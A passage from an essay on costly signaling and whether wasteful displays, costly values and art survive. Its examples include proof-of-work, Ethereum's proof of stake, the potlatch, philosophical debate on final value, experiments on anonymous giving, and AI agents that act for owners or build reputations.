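1. The sender's computer combines the recipient's address, the time and an arbitrary number.
2. It runs the hash function on the result.
3. If the output doesn't begin with the required number of zeros, it changes the arbitrary number and tries again.
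4. Once it succeeds, it attaches the solution to the email, and the recipient's computer runs the function once to check it.

Cook (2018) explains in *What is proof-of-work?* that finding an output with *n* leading zeros takes 2ⁿ attempts on average, while checking one takes a single attempt. Twenty zeros require about a million attempts, and each additional zero doubles the work. Including the recipient's address and the time in the puzzle prevents a spammer from using one solution for many emails.

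Bitcoin uses a similar puzzle to settle which payments took place. Without a bank, someone could send the same coin to two people, and both payments would look valid. *On Stake and Consensus* (Poelstra, 2015) describes the solution. Computers called miners collect recent payments into a block, add a reference to the previous block, and race to solve a puzzle based on the block's contents. The winner receives new coins and fees. The system adjusts the difficulty so that a new block appears about every ten minutes, and everyone accepts the chain of blocks that took the most computational work.

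To reverse an old payment, an attacker has to redo the block that contains it and then overtake everyone else. An attacker with a quarter of the computing power has a one in three chance of ever catching up from one block behind. The chance of catching up from six blocks behind is (1/3)⁶, or 1 in 729.

A solved proof-of-work puzzle is good evidence that somebody spent computing power or was very lucky. It doesn't show who paid for the electricity, or whether the solver is competent, honest or loyal. Bitcoin works without that information because miners usually earn more by extending the accepted record than by trying to rewrite it. Solving a puzzle gives an AI agent no similar incentive to be loyal to a partner, so it doesn't help the agent convince that partner of its loyalty.

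### Why the puzzle failed for email

Email was a harder test, because the puzzle was supposed to keep spammers out while letting legitimate senders through. In *“Proof-of-Work” Proves Not to Work*, Laurie and Clayton (2004) calculated how difficult the puzzle would have to be.

A spammer's computer cost about $1 a day to run, and advertisers paid 0.005 cents per message, so a spammer had to send 20,000 messages a day to break even. A puzzle that took 4.3 seconds per message would limit the computer to about that many and make spam unprofitable. But advertisers had once paid as much as 0.1 cents per message and might do so again. Spammers could also avoid the cost by solving the puzzles on computers they had hijacked with viruses.

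| Spammers' situation | Daily limit per computer | Time per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| They buy computers and charge 0.005 cents | 20,000 emails | 4.3 seconds |
| They buy computers and charge 0.1 cents | 2,000 emails | 43 seconds |
| They hijack a million computers, and spam must fall to 1% of legitimate email | 250 emails | 346 seconds |

Even the strictest limit would allow more than the roughly 60 emails a day that the average computer sent, not counting mailing lists, but some people send far more, and many turn on their computers just before writing. Using the records of about 50,000 customers of a British internet provider, Laurie and Clayton found that the strictest limit, applied by the hour, would hinder 13% of legitimate users. Even the 43-second puzzle would inconvenience 5%.

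A signal should be harder for a faker to send, but the hijackers could send this one more easily than honest users could. CircleID reports that Dwork also came to agree that hijacked machines had made the scheme unusable. Jean Camp and Debin Liu proposed combining puzzles with reputation, because a computer that suddenly starts sending email is almost always sending spam. According to the cryptocurrency site Nakamoto, the large email companies eventually contained spam mainly through machine learning and records of senders' past behavior.

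Proof of work has since returned as a defense against the crawlers that collect text for AI developers. In 2025 many websites began using Anubis, a program that makes a visitor's browser solve a hash puzzle, to slow these crawlers down. The crawlers' owners have far more computing power than someone reading on an old phone, so the puzzle can deter them only if crawling is barely worthwhile to them.

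### Ethereum replaces electricity with deposits

The cryptocurrency network Ethereum used proof of work until September 2022, when it switched to proof of stake. Anyone who wants to be a validator, and help maintain the ledger by voting on new blocks, now locks up a deposit of at least 32 ether, the network's currency. The network can destroy the deposit of a validator that signs contradictory blocks. Honest validators eventually get their deposits back, so the deposit, like the warranty, is expensive mainly for those who cheat.

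Cambridge Judge Business School's *New report maps Ethereum’s climate footprint with new precision* (2026) estimates that the network used about 2.4 gigawatts just before the switch to proof of stake and uses 0.90 megawatts now, a fall of more than 99.9%. Ethereum's own explainer, *Proof-of-stake vs proof-of-work*, puts the earlier consumption at 78 terawatt-hours a year, nearly four times the Cambridge figure, but the proportional saving is almost the same. Electricity use also no longer follows the currency's price. The Ethereum Foundation (2021) explained before the switch that, under proof of work, a higher price made mining more rewarding and so drew in more power. Now a higher price makes the deposits more valuable, which makes the network more secure without using more energy.

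Locking up coins doesn't burn any fuel, so proof of stake saves the world a great deal even if the validators themselves save nothing. Some critics reply that it merely hides the waste, because rivals will give up as much as the reward is worth in one way or another. They may be right about the validators, who give up the returns they could have earned by investing the locked money.

*The Economic Limits of Permissionless Consensus* (Budish, Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden, 2024) examines when deposits can do this job. A network that anyone may join needs some scarce resource, since one participant can pretend to be thousands. But a deposit deters an attacker only if honest participants can prove his guilt and agree on the punishment before he withdraws his money. Budish and his colleagues prove that a well-designed system can punish an attacker without harming anyone else if he controls less than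 two thirds of the deposits, messages arrive within a known time, and honest participants stay active. If messages can be late by any amount, an attacker with a third of the deposits may cash out before anyone notices the attack.

### Why Bitcoin kept the waste

Bitcoin still uses proof of work. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Cambridge study* (2025) estimated that it uses 138 terawatt-hours a year, about 0.5% of the world's electricity. Preliminary Cambridge figures in The Energy Mag's *Bitcoin Power Use Jumps 38% with Greener Energy Mix* (2026) put the annual rate at about 190 terawatt-hours by December 2025.

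The cryptographer Alan Szepieniec argues in *Proof-Of-Work Is Objective, Proof-Of-Stake Is Not* that this energy lets a newcomer calculate for herself which record took more effort. Under proof of stake, validators who withdrew their deposits years ago can sign a false history now, because they no longer have a deposit at risk. The false record may look as consistent as the true one, so the newcomer has to ask someone she trusts. Szepieniec considers the electricity no more wasted than the diesel in a car. Poelstra adds that staking is circular, because people must already agree on who owns the coins before anyone can stake them.

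In 2015 Poelstra called proof of stake unworkable as a way to reach agreement without trusted parties. Ethereum has used it for four years, so it can run a large network, though users rely on one another to identify which transaction history is right. Defenders of Ethereum's switch argue that mining favors whoever can afford the most specialized hardware. They concede that their system is more complicated and that a few large companies hold much of the stake.

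The two networks fit the view that waste disappears once something else can deter cheating, but they also show how long waste can last when people disagree about the substitute. Bitcoin's users put up with the electricity bill because they don't want to depend on anyone's judgment.

### How AI agents could earn trust

AI agents that trade with strangers face the same choice. An agent can usually abandon a bad reputation by starting again under a new name. Suppose it gains 5 each time it cheats a client, with a 50% chance each time of being exposed, after which nobody deals with that name again. On average it cheats two clients per name and gains 10. It would be deterred by having to post a deposit of more than 10, forfeited on exposure, or by a rule that every new agent must burn more than 10 before it can trade.

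The honest agent gets a deposit back but never recovers what it burned. Over 100 jobs, though, that loss is only 0.1 per job. A deposit requires someone to decide when the agent forfeits it. Burning needs no such judge, because clients only have to hear about the cheating and stay away. Burning could therefore remain useful where agents serve clients in different countries and neither side accepts the other's courts.

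The systems developers have built so far mostly avoid burning money. In August 2025, developers proposed ERC-8004, a standard that gives AI agents public registries on Ethereum, and the registries went live in January 2026. One records agents' identities, another records clients' feedback, and a third records the results of independent checks, whose checkers may put up deposits. According to its text, the standard can't guarantee that an agent has the abilities it advertises, and fake clients can inflate an agent's ratings. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, from October 2025, uses cryptographic signatures so that merchants can tell approved shopping agents from other bots.

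Another possibility is to tie each account to a living person. The computer scientist Bryan Ford proposes this approach, called proof of personhood, as an alternative to both wasting energy and rewarding wealth. He compares proof of stake to a company in which shareholders vote in proportion to their shares. Proof of personhood would stop one owner from posing as a thousand, but it wouldn't show whether that owner was honest.

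### What the potlatch was for

Bostrom's third doubt is that the displays that survive may have no worth in themselves. He grants that humor, music and poetry enrich life apart from any social benefit, but is less sure about fashion, or about the posturing that leads to gang violence. Future signals might be like a nightingale's song or more like a toad's croak, and a hash with twenty leading zeros seems closer to the croak.

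The human example in that passage is the Kwakiutl potlatch, a ceremony at which the Kwakwaka'wakw of British Columbia, whom anthropologists long called the Kwakiutl, marked events such as marriages and the inheritance of a title. Hosts gave guests blankets and other goods, and the guests served as witnesses. Some chiefs also burned valuable oil or broke decorated copper plates to shame a rival. Ruth Benedict made this rivalry famous in *Patterns of Culture* (1934), where she portrayed it as megalomania.

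Later scholars disputed how typical competitive potlatches were. In *Fighting with Property* (1950), Helen Codere argued that they grew after a trading post opened at Fort Rupert in 1849, because trade brought new wealth and rivals competed through gifts as warfare declined. Philip Drucker and Robert Heizer replied in 1967 that hostile potlatches were exceptional and that most potlatches publicly confirmed titles the host had already inherited. Stuart Piddocke argued in 1965 that in earlier times potlatches also moved food from groups with plenty to groups that were short. Codere herself described playful potlatches in 1956. The evidence is hard to interpret, partly because Canada banned the potlatch from 1885 to 1951, driving it underground.

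If Drucker and Heizer are right, destruction was a minor part of the potlatch, which was more like a way of registering land ownership at a feast. The potlatch also gave people reasons to carve masks and perform songs and dances. But Codere's history supports Bostrom's worry in another way. If new wealth and the end of warfare could make the same ceremony so much more wasteful, a display that is worthwhile now may not stay worthwhile when conditions change.

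### A song or a hash

Miller (2000), in *An Infinite Variety of Waste*, points out that the cost of a courtship display can take almost any form. Likewise, the maker who has to waste 4 could burn it or commission a symphony, and the arithmetic would be the same.

Suppose she loves music, and each symphony gives her 2 worth of pleasure. If the maker of the bad product loves music equally, a symphony that costs 4 no longer deters him, because he earns 3 from his first sales, gets 2 worth of pleasure, and comes out 1 ahead. To deter him, customers would have to insist on a symphony that costs 6. She is then as well off as if she had burned 4, and a symphony gets made. But if a rival has a good product and no interest in music, and his customers accept burned money, he spends only 4 and has 2 more than she does to reinvest.

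Human customers who listened to the symphony and enjoyed it could make up for this disadvantage by choosing her over an equally reliable rival. But an obedient AI system that buys supplies for an owner who cares only about price and quality would treat the symphony as 4 or 6 units of spending, and would learn as much from a burned coin.

It might even trust the coin more. Checking a hash takes one calculation, but nobody can tell what a symphony cost by listening to it, now that AI can compose one for almost nothing. She could pay a human orchestra and publish the receipt, but the orchestra could secretly return half the money, whereas nobody can return a burned coin. To be believed, she would need someone to inspect the orchestra's accounts. AI makes many displays unnecessary, but AI auditors could do this inspection for very little, which could make it easier to spend the remaining waste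 on music.

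## Whether a value that began as a signal is still valued for its own sake

The fourth premise of the signaling reply is that people will still value the surviving displays for their own sake. This depends on what people want now, which may differ from the reason they evolved to want it. For example, a company can commission a symphony to prove that its product is good even if nobody there likes music, in which case signaling would have preserved the symphony but not the love of it.

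### Hunger and nutrition

When Hanson explains behavior as signaling, people often object that they are just following their feelings. In a 2017 post, he compared this objection to claiming that people eat because they are hungry and not for nutrition. Hunger is the immediate cause of eating, and the need for nutrition explains why people get hungry.

His colleague Bryan Caplan replied on Econlib that hunger is often the real reason. He suggests offering people a choice between flavor and nutrition, and expects many to stuff themselves with tasty food they know is unhealthy. Likewise, most people go to considerable trouble to have sex without having children. The desire for sex evolved because it led to children, but it persists when contraception prevents them.

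The same test works for display. A violinist wants the music itself if she would play just as much on an island with no listeners, and only the admiration if she would stop. Many violinists would probably play less but not stop, which suggests that they want both.

### What "for its own sake" means

Philosophers often contrast intrinsic value with instrumental value. In *Two distinctions in goodness*, first published in 1983, Korsgaard (1996) argues that this combines two separate contrasts. The first is about where a thing's value comes from. Intrinsic value is value a thing has in itself, while extrinsic value comes from something else, such as its history. The second is about how people value the thing, either as an end (final value) or as a means to something else (instrumental value).

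A thing can have final value, meaning that it is valued as an end, without having intrinsic value. *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of the pen Abraham Lincoln used to sign the Emancipation Proclamation. The pen's value is extrinsic, because an identical pen from the same shop would not be special, but a historian may still treasure it as an end. In the debate about costly values, "for its own sake" refers to final value, so a collector can love a painting for its own sake even if she would lose interest on learning that it was a forgery.

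Langton (2007), in *Objective and Unconditioned Value*, describes a philistine who values a Picasso only because it impresses his friends. She also points out that people value some things neither purely for their own sake nor as a means, as when a man values his wedding ring because of his marriage. Someone might value a hymn in the same way because her grandmother sang it, even if she had no audience.

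| Why an owner values a painting | If nobody else could ever see it |
|---|---|
| She loves looking at it | She keeps it |
| It impresses her friends | She sells it |
| It belonged to her mother | She keeps it |
| She loves it, but only while other people admire it | Her love may fade |

The last case resembles Korsgaard's example of a beautifully enameled frying pan, which she thinks people can value for its own sake, but only on condition that it is useful. Love of this kind is sincere, but it does little to help a seemingly wasteful value persist, because the love ends when the display becomes useless. The fourth premise requires a stronger love that would continue without any further benefit.

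### The dispute over hidden motives

Kevin Simler and Hanson argue in *The Elephant in the Brain* (2018) that people are often wrong about their own motives. Hanson told Wiblin and Harris (2018) in *Why we have to lie to ourselves* that the book examines ten areas of life. For each, it gives the usual explanation for what people do, collects facts that don't fit, and proposes a motive that fits them better.

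Education is one example. Hanson used to attend lectures at Stanford without enrolling, and nobody minded, so anyone nearby who only wanted to learn could have done so for free. The last year of high school or college raises pay about three times as much as other years do, although students don't learn more in it. Simler and Hanson conclude that students are mainly showing how smart, conscientious and conformist they are. They accept that students also learn, but think learning is a smaller part of the explanation than people say.

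They explain the self-deception by arguing that people judge one another by motives. Hitting someone, for example, is forgivable only if it was an accident. Hanson therefore compares the conscious mind to a press secretary, who has to give a respectable account of decisions someone else made.

In Conversations with Tyler's *Robin Hanson on Signaling and Self-Deception* (2018), the economist Tyler Cowen asked how much of human behavior ultimately comes from signaling. Hanson answered that in a rich society it is "well over 90 percent". This was a quick guess, and facts that don't fit the usual explanation of a behavior could also reflect habit or enjoyment. Cowen suggested that people may simply like signaling. Hanson largely accepted this but said his complaint was about the harm to others, as when men who prove their strength in daily battles might enjoy it until they all die at 25.

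Caplan thinks enjoyment matters because it can reduce the waste in signaling. Standard signaling models imply so much waste because they assume that people dislike sending the signal. If the able workers in Spence's model enjoyed studying enough, earning their diplomas would waste nothing. Caplan concedes that some waste could remain, since a person who loves a game may not enjoy the last hour of playing it. In a comment on his post, David Friedman added that enjoyment makes a signal unreliable if people who lack the quality it signals enjoy sending it too.

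Hanson and Caplan are partly answering different questions. Hanson wants to predict behavior and design better institutions, while Caplan wants to know whether signaling makes people worse off. The fourth premise is about what people want, so it depends on Caplan's question. But if Hanson is right about self-deception, a violinist's claim that she would play without an audience is weak evidence, and researchers have to watch what people do.

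### Whether the origin of a value discredits it

A musician's love of music can be real even if it evolved to attract mates. Parental love evolved because loving parents left more descendants, and parents still love their children.

*A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (Street, 2006) raises the harder question of whether the things people love are worth loving. Street argues against realism, the view that some things are good regardless of anyone's attitudes to them, including the attitudes people would have after reflection. She starts by claiming that natural selection greatly influenced what people value. Creatures who saw danger as a reason to approach, or kinship as a reason to attack, left few descendants. A realist then has to explain how this influence relates to the truth about value, and Street finds both possible answers unacceptable.

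If selection influenced people's values in ways unrelated to which values are true, people could have arrived at true values only by luck. Careful reflection wouldn't help, because people can test a value only against their other values, which selection also influenced.

The realist may reply that selection favored ancestors who could see what was truly good. Street considers this bad science. She thinks people believe they should care for their children because parents who did so left more surviving offspring, and this explanation works whether or not the belief is true. It is also simpler than the realist's, and it covers tendencies that many people now reject, such as favoring members of their own group.

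The argument applies easily to art. If people admire difficult performances because ancestors who admired them chose better mates or allies, people would admire such performances even if they had no objective worth.

Realists have several replies:

- Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, argues that the three main objections to the idea that moral attitudes track moral facts all fail.
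- Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, picks a particular claim about value and argues that a realist can accept one of Street's options if the claim is true and the other if it is false. The dilemma then adds nothing to the doubts realists already had.
- A common response, which *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street’s Darwinian Dilemma* (2011) sets out, is that the argument would also refute realism about reasons for belief. Few people accept that what the evidence supports depends on their attitudes.

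A realist can also say that enjoyment is good and that selection made people enjoy music, so music is worth having however the enjoyment arose. Street argues in the parallel case of pain that if pain is bad only because the sufferer dislikes it, its badness depends on an attitude. Some realists can accept this, because they never meant to deny that value can depend on likes and dislikes of that kind.

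Street thinks value depends on what people would still care about after testing each of their attitudes against the rest, so she does not conclude that nothing matters. On her view, a love of music can have value whatever its origin, as long as it survives this test. Some tastes would fail it. For example, a man who thinks he prefers opera because it is the finest music may lose the taste when he realizes he adopted it to impress his colleagues.

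Even if the debunking argument succeeds, it doesn't favor a competitor with stricter values. The desire to survive is the first example on Street's list of values that selection explains, and the argument counts against the saver's wish for ever more wealth at least as much as against the patron's love of art.

### Giving when nobody can know

Researchers can test motives by removing the audience. In an online experiment reported in *Signaling when no one is watching* (Jordan and Rand, 2019), participants could split 30 cents with a stranger or keep it all. They were anonymous and would not meet again. About two thirds shared, but they gave up only 15 cents, so the result doesn't show how many would make a large sacrifice in secret.

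Jordan and Rand doubt that anonymity removes the influence of reputation. In their experiments, participants rated their outrage at a player who refused to share. Some participants also had a chance to share money themselves, which would be a better sign of their trustworthiness than condemning someone else. If outrage partly serves to impress observers, it should be stronger in people who had no such chance. Even with no observers, outrage among 8,440 participants in seven experiments averaged 35.2 on a 100-point scale without the chance to share and 30.2 with it. The same pattern appeared in experiments in which 6,076 people could pay to punish the selfish player.

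Jordan and Rand propose that people follow a rule of thumb that their reputation is usually at stake, because checking takes effort. The difference in outrage is only about a sixth of a standard deviation, but the experiments varied only one cue, so they don't measure how much reputation contributes overall. They do suggest how a feeling can be sincere even if it began as a signal. Participants had nothing to gain by claiming to be angry, yet they were angrier when anger would have made a better signal.

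In the punishment experiments, the chance to share had a larger effect on people who deliberated less. If a rule of thumb causes some anonymous punishment or generosity, an AI adviser that always checks whether anyone is watching could reduce that behavior.

### What happened when donors could avoid being asked

People may also give because refusing is unpleasant. In *Testing for Altruism and Social Pressure in Charitable Giving*, DellaVigna, List and Malmendier (2012) sent fundraisers to 7,668 households near Chicago for either a well-known local children's hospital or an unfamiliar charity from another state. Some households got no warning. Others got a flyer on the door the day before, giving the hour of the visit, and a third group's flyer also had a box to tick to decline the visit.

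People who enjoy giving should make sure to be at home, while people who give under pressure should stay away.

| | No warning | Flyer | Flyer with a box to tick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened the door | 41% | about 37% | about 32% |
| Gave to the children's hospital | 7% | no clear fall | about 5% |
| Gave to the other charity | 5% | no clear fall | about 3% |

The fall in giving came almost entirely from gifts of $10 or less. People who wanted to give but disliked visitors could have donated by mail or online, but only one household did.

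DellaVigna and his colleagues estimated what households felt by combining these results with a second experiment, which paid people to answer surveys. Refusing the hospital's fundraiser was about as unpleasant as losing $3.75, and refusing the other charity's was like losing $1.44. Three quarters of the people they approached had no altruism toward either charity, and half of those who gave would rather have avoided the visit. The hospital's campaign raised $0.24 per household after expenses but left the average household $1.10 worse off.

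The remaining donors seemed to want to give, but perhaps not just because they cared about sick children. Economists distinguish pure altruism, a concern for how much the charity receives, from warm glow, the pleasure of being the one who gives. A hospital can use a donor's hundredth dollar about as well as her first, so a pure altruist has little reason to stop early. The estimates implied that these donors would almost never give more than $50, which fits warm glow better. Both motives can make giving an end in itself, but if an anonymous stranger covered the hospital's needs, only the warm-glow donor would still want to give.

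These results come only from door-to-door fundraising. In a 2012 post on an Oxford University Press blog, the researchers guessed that the results would extend to phone campaigns and charity banquets but less to appeals by mail. Households that refused at the door may also have given generously elsewhere. Still, an obedient AI system that handled its owner's calls and visitors would work like the box on the flyer. It would prevent many small gifts that people make only under pressure, but not the ones they want to make.

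### Why sincere feeling can be the best signal

Robert Frank argued that emotions such as guilt and sympathy make people attractive partners. Suppose two people could start a business that earns each of them 6 if both are honest. Either could secretly cheat and take 10, leaving the other with a loss. A partner who only calculates will cheat. Someone whose guilt would feel as bad as losing 5 gets 10 − 5 = 5 from cheating, which is less than 6, so she stays honest. If others can tell who would feel guilty, they will choose her, and the calculating rival will earn nothing. Her conscience gives her this advantage because it keeps her honest even when cheating would bring in more money.

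*Defectors Cannot Be Detected during “Small Talk” with Strangers* describes a model in which emotions produce both generous acts and visible signs that are hard to fake. The model depends on others being able to read those signs, but as the paper's title indicates, a short conversation was not enough to reveal who would cheat.

Actions may reveal more than expressions about whether someone cares. *Cooperating to show that you care* applies signaling theory to help between partners. Suppose a favor takes 5 units of effort. Someone who values her friend's recovery at 4 units gives up only 1 on balance by helping, while someone pretending to care gives up all 5. Help is therefore an easier signal to send for someone who sincerely cares.

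Another possible sign of sincerity is helping without first checking how much the favor will take, since someone who loves her friend may not think to check. *Cooperate without looking* (Hoffman, Yoeli and Nowak, 2015) explores this behavior in theory. Suppose a favor usually takes one hour, but one time in ten it takes 20. A friend who checks first will help only when it takes one hour, and will be absent when the need is greatest. A friend who never checks spends an average of 2.9 hours per request instead of 0.9, which makes sense if being trusted is worth at least two more hours per request.

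Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016), in *Uncalculating cooperation is used to signal trustworthiness*, found that observers put more trust in people who helped without first checking the cost, and that participants were less likely to check the cost when someone was watching. They suggested that this helps explain extreme altruism, ethical principles and romantic love.

The result may not be reliable, because the only replication attempt listed in FORRT's atlas failed. That attempt was part of *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market* (Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues, 2024), which successfully replicated 54% of the studies it repeated and found effects averaging 45% of their original size. This one failure leaves the theory with little experimental support but doesn't refute it.

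Audiences may prefer people who think before they act. In experiments reported in *How Reputation Does (and Does Not) Drive People to Punish Without Looking* (Jordan and Kteily, 2023), participants could read opposing articles before deciding whether to sign a petition to punish someone. Evaluators from their own political side preferred signers who had read the articles, and participants read more when evaluators could see whether they had. These results may not apply to helping, because a friend who helps without hesitation looks loyal, whereas hasty punishment may look careless.

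### If motives could be inspected or edited

Uploads and AI systems might someday be able to show one another their motives. Auditors can't yet check an AI system's motives reliably, but if motives could be checked, Frank's argument would be much stronger. Partners would choose those who were honest even when no one was watching, and pretenders would lose their advantage.

That would protect only the motives partners look for. A partner wants to know that an upload is loyal, and its love of poetry is no evidence of that. Partners also don't need its devotion to benefit anyone else. In the model in *Why human societies adopt rigid moral rules*, contributions to a common project can earn trust even when they help nobody, as with the hunters' feasts. Sincere devotion to a pointless ritual could then earn as much trust as equally sincere devotion to feeding the hungry.

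Anyone who can read motives precisely may also be able to change them. Suppose allies reward a genuine love of opera with 3 units a year, and an upload can install that love for 1 unit. The love would pass Caplan's test, since the upload would enjoy opera even when alone. But if allies later rewarded a love of racing instead, competing uploads would replace the taste, and any that refused would fall behind. Allies who depend on a motive would want proof that nobody could remove it after the deal. Uploads might therefore make their loyalty permanent but keep changing their tastes in art to match what allies reward.

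### A patron who lets her AI choose

An owner with an obedient AI system doesn't need to change herself. Suppose a patron can commission an opera or a sculpture, each for 10. She loves the opera, but it impresses few of her allies. She is indifferent to the sculpture, but allies who admire it will give her better deals.

| Work | Extra income from allies | Worth of her own enjoyment | Change in her wealth | Change including enjoyment |
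|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opera | 3 | 12 | −7 | +5 |
| Sculpture | 14 | 0 | +4 | +4 |

The AI commissions the sculpture if she tells it to choose art solely for its effect on allies, and the opera if she tells it to count her own enjoyment as well. It follows her instructions equally well either way, but only the first instruction makes her richer. She could commission both works, but the opera would then be a private expense of 7, leaving her 7 behind a rival who bought only the sculpture.

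Before AI, she might have had to develop real taste to choose impressive art, and that taste could have given her pleasure of its own. The AI can now judge the art for her, but this doesn't give her that pleasure. If her allies stopped caring about art, the AI would cancel the next sculpture immediately. She would still want the opera, because 12 is more than 10.

Others may value the sculpture for its own sake even though she values it only as a means. The artist may love making it and the allies may love seeing it, just as the friends of Langton's philistine may love his Picasso. But the allies may have AI systems assess her commissions, so that no person need ever look at the sculpture. Or each ally may admire it only because the others do, and none would miss it if they all stopped admiring it at the same time.

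Allies might care whether she chose the work herself. They would have to reward her sincerity with an extra 11 for the opera to bring in as much as the sculpture. Friends might do so because they want to share her tastes, but a supplier who wants prompt payment has no reason to.

### Whether the fourth premise holds

People now hold many values for their own sake that may have begun as signals. In experiments, people share a little money in secret, and some donors give even when they could easily avoid the fundraiser. The fourth premise is therefore plausible as a description of the present, although the experiments involve small sums and can't rule out that people give out of habits they formed while others were watching.

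It is much weaker as a prediction. Selection worked through desires because animals and early humans couldn't calculate which songs or gifts would bring them descendants. An owner whose AI can make that calculation will get the same benefit without the desire, just as a competitor can explore without enjoying play. The survival of a display would then be poor evidence that its owner cared about it.

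The premise is most likely to hold where the audience wants the feeling itself. A friend wants company from someone who enjoys being there, and an AI system that sends perfect gifts on its owner's behalf doesn't provide that. The premise may also hold where audiences love the art, whatever the patron feels. Better information could help audiences get more of what they care about. Hanson argues that if people knew which medicines worked, those who wanted to show they cared would buy those medicines. Similarly, donors who only want approval would fund better charities if the people they hoped to impress cared about the results and could see them.
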